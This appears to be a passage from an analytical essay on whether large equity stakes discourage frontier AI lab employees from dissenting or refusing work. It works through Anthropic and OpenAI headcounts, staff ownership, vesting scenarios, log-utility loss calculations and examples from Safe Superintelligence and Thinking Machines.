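Silence is even harder to study, because people who keep quiet to protect their stakes leave no record of their disagreement. For example, two labs might each have 1,000 employees. At the lab with small stakes, 100 people disagree with their leaders and all of them say so. At the lab with large stakes, 400 disagree, but 300 keep quiet to protect their shares. An outsider would count 100 dissenters at each lab and might wrongly conclude that the size of the stakes made no difference.

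The same difficulty affects every case from 2026. If Wang's guess is right, at least 90% of frontier lab staff did not sign the petition. Some were probably worried about their shares, and others thought a slowdown was a bad idea. When OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, thezvi observed that current staff did not comment. They may have been afraid, known facts that supported the company, or thought it wrong to discuss a colleague's dismissal in public.

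The views of people who have left can be just as hard to infer. *OpenAI exodus* reports that William Saunders answered "no comment" when asked why he had resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team in February 2024. The exit papers that became public three months later are one possible reason for such answers. Nothing comparable has become public about the labs' exit terms in 2026, but outsiders did not know about OpenAI's terms in early 2024 either.

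An anonymous survey of lab staff would help show whether equity deters dissent, particularly if the same people answered before and after a large share sale. Staff could say whether they had concerns they had not raised, and roughly how much of their wealth was in unvested shares. We could learn more about deterrence from even a small survey than from many more public resignations, because the survey would include people who had said nothing.

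OpenAI's outside assessors might have been able to gather something similar, but their access to staff is limited. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Sydney Von Arx, a critic of the arrangement, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff had argued about Brockman's donations.

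According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its trade secrets, and Apollo can disclose that the company declined to confirm something. But an employee who isn't on the list and has kept quiet for fear of losing her shares would have to risk OpenAI finding out that she wanted to talk.

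## Whether refusal would cost more if fewer staff held larger stakes

The staff disputes of 2026 took place at companies that were hiring fast, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is shrinking. If AI systems later took over much of the work, a lab might need far fewer people, and each might hold a larger equity stake and have more to lose by refusing.

### Headcounts are still rising

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, around 170% more than a year earlier, according to International Business Times UK. That implies it had about 2,000 in September 2025 and that at least 60% of its staff have joined since. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been there for nine months.

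OpenAI grew from 770 people in November 2023 to about 4,500 in March 2026. It planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. There seems to be no later public count. Google doesn't publish a headcount for Google DeepMind.

Meta is a partial exception. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the small team building its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, who led the division, told staff that each remaining person would be more "load-bearing". But this was a reorganisation of one division, and Meta was still recruiting for the team it had spared.

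AI has already changed whom Anthropic hires. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's own researchers, reports that by August Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, and about a third of machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. The number of technical staff still grew, but sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Anthropic published the study a month before it sold shares to the public, when it had an obvious interest in making its AI look productive.

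The company's revenue has also grown much faster than its headcount. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while headcount rose a little more than fivefold. A lab can therefore end up with few staff for its size without dismissing anyone, by hiring more slowly than it grows.

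### How much of the companies staff own

At the offering price of $83, Anthropic employees' options and RSUs were worth about $232bn. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the whole company at about $1.5 trillion at that price, counting every outstanding option and RSU as a share, so staff awards made up about 15% of the company. Employees' actual stake could be higher, because the $232bn leaves out shares they had already bought with their options and kept, or a little lower, because former staff hold some of the options.

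Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) says the $232bn excludes the seven co-founders. The other 5,300 people therefore hold an average of nearly $44m each, rather than the $18m they would average if the total included the co-founders' shares. The co-founders separately own about 9% of the company, which is about 60% as much as the other 5,300 hold combined.

Stakes also vary widely among ordinary staff. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100m each, another 2,800 hold more than $10m, and 5,100 in all hold more than $1m, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports a lower estimate from the research firm Sacra, which counted only vested equity and found that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least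 $1m. Both firms rely on models because Anthropic discloses only totals. If both estimates are roughly right, more than 2,000 employees are millionaires only when we count shares they have yet to earn.

The totals allow a rough estimate of how much is unvested. Of the $119bn in option gains at the end of September, about $73bn had vested, leaving 39% unvested, or about $55bn at $83 a share. The RSUs were worth around $90bn, and the accounting costs Anthropic reported in June suggest that staff had earned only about an eighth of them. Options and RSUs combined, about $135bn of the $232bn, or nearly 60%, was probably still unvested when the company listed. Nearly all of that belongs to current employees, an average of about $25m each, because people who leave lose their unvested shares.

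OpenAI's staff ownership is harder to estimate. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it said its nonprofit owned 26% and Microsoft 27%, which left 47% for current and former staff and all other investors combined. Greg Brockman, its president, testified that his stake was worth about $30bn, Mint reports. That is about 3.5% of the company at its $852bn valuation. The company's British accounts give some idea of what ordinary staff receive. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that OpenAI's 110 staff in Britain cost £258m in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards.

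Stakes this large give Anthropic's staff little formal control. The co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Employees' Class E shares vote only on limited matters, and the number each employee holds depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By the newsletter's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the board. With fewer employees, each would probably have a larger part of the staff vote.

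### What happens to the shares of people who leave

The average staff stake at Anthropic has grown because the share price rose much faster than the headcount, not because staff numbers fell. In May 2025 investors valued the company at about $58bn. If staff owned 15% of it then too, their holding was worth $8.7bn, or at most about $9m each for a staff of at least 940. By November 2026 the average had risen to nearly $44m, although the company had several times as many staff.

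For the same reason, when people joined matters more than how senior they are. Options that Anthropic granted up to the end of 2023 had an average purchase price of 52 cents. The company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, joined in April 2024 and held about 9.5 million shares and options when it listed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth nearly $790m at the offering price, before the cost of exercising the options. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, expects some junior people who joined early to end up richer than senior people who joined just before the listing.

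Employees who leave a shrinking lab keep their vested shares, so only their unvested shares could go to the people who stay. In an invented example, a company is worth $1 trillion, and its 5,000 employees own 10% of it in equal stakes of $20m. Half of each stake has vested. If 4,500 employees leave and the company's value doesn't change, they keep $45bn of vested shares and forfeit $45bn of unvested ones. The company can cancel the forfeited shares or grant the same number to the 500 who remain.

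| What the company does with the leavers' unvested shares | Stake of each person who stays | Part of it unvested |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels all of them | About $21m | 50% |
| Grants half of them to those who stay | About $66m | 85% |
| Grants all of them to those who stay | $110m | 91% |

Cancelling the shares adds only about $1m to each remaining stake, because the benefit is spread over every shareholder, including outside investors. Even if the company grants all the cancelled shares again, each person ends up with $110m. Dividing the whole $100bn pool by 500 would give each person $200m, but the company would have to grant another $45bn in new shares to reach that figure, or the share price would have to rise by about 80%.

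If the company made no new grants, the remaining staff would eventually lose only their salaries and any grants they might have received later by leaving. With vesting over four years, the unvested half of each stake would vest within that time. As the company shrank, staff could then lose less by refusing.

### Whether a lab would rather pay for computing

A lab that replaced some of its staff with computers would have to choose between granting the remaining staff more shares and spending more on computing. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895bn, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8bn due within a year. Its personnel costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $4.8bn, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. At that rate, its computing bill for the coming year is more than ten times its personnel costs.

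In April 2026 the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, passed its monthly personnel costs excluding share pay, which were probably around $200m. The comparison slightly overstates the value of that use, because customer prices include a profit margin, and it leaves out share pay, which made up nearly two-thirds of personnel costs in the latest quarter. Still, if the company can get more work from an extra dollar of computing than from an extra dollar of pay, it has a reason to grant fewer shares.

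Paying for computing can also shrink the fraction of the company that staff own. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110bn of new investment at a valuation of $730bn before the investment. Existing shareholders then owned about 87% of a company worth $840bn, so an employee's 0.01% stake became 0.0087%. The stake was still worth $73m, because the company now had the investors' cash, but the employee will receive a smaller share of any later growth.

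Competition for staff has the opposite effect. If every rival wants the 500 people who remain, the company may have to give them very large grants to keep them. Researchers who expect AI to replace them doubt that this bargaining power will last. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, and the two could well apply to different people at the same company.

### The felt cost of a stake ten times larger

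Suppose the larger stakes do appear. In another invented example, a $100bn pool is split equally among either 5,000 employees, who get $20m each, or 500 employees, who get $200m each. Someone who loses her whole stake loses ten times as many dollars at the smaller company.

The pain of the loss may rise much less than the loss itself. The formula used earlier assumes people value money by its logarithm, so doubling someone's wealth always feels like the same improvement, whether from $1m to $2m or from $100m to $200m. The felt loss is the logarithm of the ratio of her wealth before the loss to her wealth after it.

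Give each employee $2m in other savings. At the larger company she has $22m in all and falls to $2m, so the felt loss is

ln(22 / 2) = ln 11 ≈ 2.40.

At the smaller company she falls from $202m to $2m, and the felt loss is

ln(202 / 2) = ln 101 ≈ 4.62.

The second loss is 1.9 times the first. It amounts to halving her wealth almost seven times, compared with about three and a half times at the larger company.

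Now suppose that each of them has already sold half her stake, and ignore tax. The employee with a $20m stake has $10m from the sale as well as her $2m in savings, so losing the other half takes her from $22m to $12m:

ln(22 / 12) ≈ 0.61.

The employee with a $200m stake falls from $202m to $102m:

ln(202 / 102) ≈ 0.68.

The loss is still ten times larger in dollars, but the felt loss is only about 13% greater, because this formula depends on the fraction of wealth lost and both women lose nearly half of what they own.

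| Part of the stake lost | Felt loss from a $20m stake | Felt loss from a $200m stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 1.70 | 2.22 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 4.62 |

As a person's stake grows much larger than their other savings, the felt cost of losing a fraction f of it approaches −ln(1 − f). If half the stake is at risk, that cost cannot exceed about 0.69. Once the stake is that large, its size matters much only if nearly all of it is at risk.

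An employee who stands to lose 90% of a $20m stake therefore has more to fear than one who stands to lose half of a $200m stake (1.70 compared with 0.68). The shares people have yet to sell or earn may matter more than the size of their stakes. An employee who resigns always loses the shares she has yet to earn, but rarely loses those she has earned and not yet sold.

Leaving is therefore far more painful at a company that divides large new grants among a small staff than at one whose existing shares have risen in value. In the earlier example, the 500 people who received all the leavers' unvested shares ended up with $110m each, of which only $10m had vested. If one of them had $2m in savings, resigning would take her from $112m to $12m, a felt loss of 2.23. If her stake had instead reached $110m because the share price had risen, half of it would have vested, and the felt loss would be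 about 0.68.

Someone who refuses work but doesn't resign only risks these losses. If refusal brings a 10% chance of dismissal and half of each stake is unvested, the expected felt cost is about 0.06 at the larger company and 0.07 at the smaller one, while the expected dollar cost rises from $1m to $10m.

Even losing $10m may frighten people less if their wealth has changed by a similar amount in a single day. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, the awards rose in value from $232bn at Anthropic's offering price to more than $270bn at the first day's close. That added about $7m to the average stake.

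### If people value every dollar equally

The logarithm is only one assumption about how people value money. If every dollar matters equally, the felt cost rises tenfold with the stake, and selling half the stake beforehand doesn't change that ratio. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumption. Its last two columns compare the felt cost at the smaller company with that at the larger one.

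| What doubling her wealth does to the value of an extra dollar | Losing the whole stake | Losing the unsold half |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 times as great | 10 times as great |
| Cuts it by 29% | 3.9 times | 3.4 times |
| Halves it (the logarithm) | 1.9 times | 1.1 times |
| Cuts it by three-quarters | 1.1 times | 0.13 times |

In the last row, losing half of a $200m stake hurts much less than losing half of a $20m stake, because $102m already buys almost everything the person wants. The independence view would then be right about people with large stakes, provided they had sold enough. Few economic studies show which row describes someone with $100m, and different people probably belong in different rows.

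An employee who plans to spend the money on herself probably belongs near the bottom of the table, while one who plans to give it away may belong near the top, because the hundredth million can do about as much good for a charity as the first. Mint describes a strong culture at Anthropic of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. For employees who have pledged shares under the company's matching scheme, having ten times the stake may feel like having ten times as much to lose by refusing. The company can't take back shares an employee has already transferred to a charitable account, but she can't donate shares until they vest.

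### When there is nowhere else to go

All these calculations assume that an employee who loses unvested shares gets nothing in their place. Today a rival lab would often replace much of what she gives up, but if AI had taken over most of the work, rivals might not be hiring.

The employee in the earlier example has a $20m stake, half of it unvested, and this calculation treats her vested half and her $2m in savings as safe. If a rival gives her shares worth $8m when she leaves, her wealth falls from $22m to $20m, a felt loss of only 0.10. If the best offer she can find includes shares worth $1m, her wealth falls to $13m, a felt loss of 0.53. The second loss is more than five times the first, although her stake is the same.

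The job market could therefore matter more than the concentration of shares. It would matter most to recent hires with ordinary skills, who have few vested shares and would struggle to get a job at another lab. A well-known researcher might still receive several offers. Benson told CNN that very few people leave Anthropic and that its staff understand what they would be giving up, even though rivals are still paying enormous sums. He gave no figures, and most of Anthropic's staff had joined only recently.

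### The greater power of one refusal

A smaller staff could also make each refusal more effective, which might persuade someone to accept a higher cost. If one employee's refusal today had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping a dangerous training run and an expected cost to her of $1m, refusals would cost staff an average of $1bn in total for each run they stopped. If the staff shrank to a tenth of its size and each person's expected cost rose to $10m, but the chance of success rose to 1 in 20, the total would fall to $200m. Wilmers and colleagues found that the time people have to check the work of AI agents now limits how much the agents can do. This gives some reason to expect that refusals would become more effective, since a lab with few people able to check that work would find it hard to lose one of them. But a manager could reassign her agents to a colleague within minutes, and better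 AI may need less checking. The chance of success could then fall while her own stake kept rising.

### Two small labs worth billions

Some labs already have very few staff for their value. Investors reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, at $32bn in April 2025, when it had about 20 employees. That is $1.6bn per employee, compared with about $280m at Anthropic when it listed. Founders and investors probably held most of the shares, so employees' own stakes would have been worth less than these averages.

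Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and Sutskever turned it down. A sale would presumably have turned his colleagues' shares into cash or into Meta stock they could sell. His refusal fits the conviction view, although he may also have expected the shares to be worth more later. Gross, who was chief executive, left for Meta that June, about a year after the company began. If his founder's shares vested evenly over four years, he gave up about three-quarters of them. The public doesn't know the real terms or how much of the loss Meta made up.

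Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2bn in July 2025 at a valuation of $12bn, or about $240m for each of its roughly 50 staff. Wired reported that month that Meta had approached more than a dozen of them, that most of the offers were worth $200m to $500m over four years, and that nobody had accepted. They had turned down far more than most lab staff would lose by resigning. But staying let them keep shares that might become worth even more, so they weren't necessarily putting principle before money.

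Thinking Machines opened in February 2025, and some of its staff left within a year. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with a colleague, Sam Schoenholz. Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, its technology chief, so his departure may not have been entirely his choice. On ordinary four-year terms starting when the company opened, each of them would have earned less than a quarter of his shares by January, and none if the terms included a one-year cliff. Founders can often negotiate better terms, and we don't know what these people gave up.

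These departures show that a very large stake on paper doesn't always keep people from leaving. They are poor evidence about dissent, because nobody is known to have left either company in protest. The shares were also risky, because both companies were young and had little or no revenue. If an employee thought her shares had a one in five chance of being worth $100m and would otherwise be worthless, she would have been giving up $20m on average, which a rival could more easily match.

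There is no known refusal of assigned work at either lab. In a company of 20 people, the founders choose colleagues who share their aims, and someone with doubts can take them straight to the chief executive. But a large lab that shrank would have hired its staff over many years for many kinds of work, and more of them might disagree with its leaders. If the lab had also gone public, as Anthropic has, its staff could sell their vested shares within the company's trading rules, whereas Gross's and Tulloch's shares had no public market.
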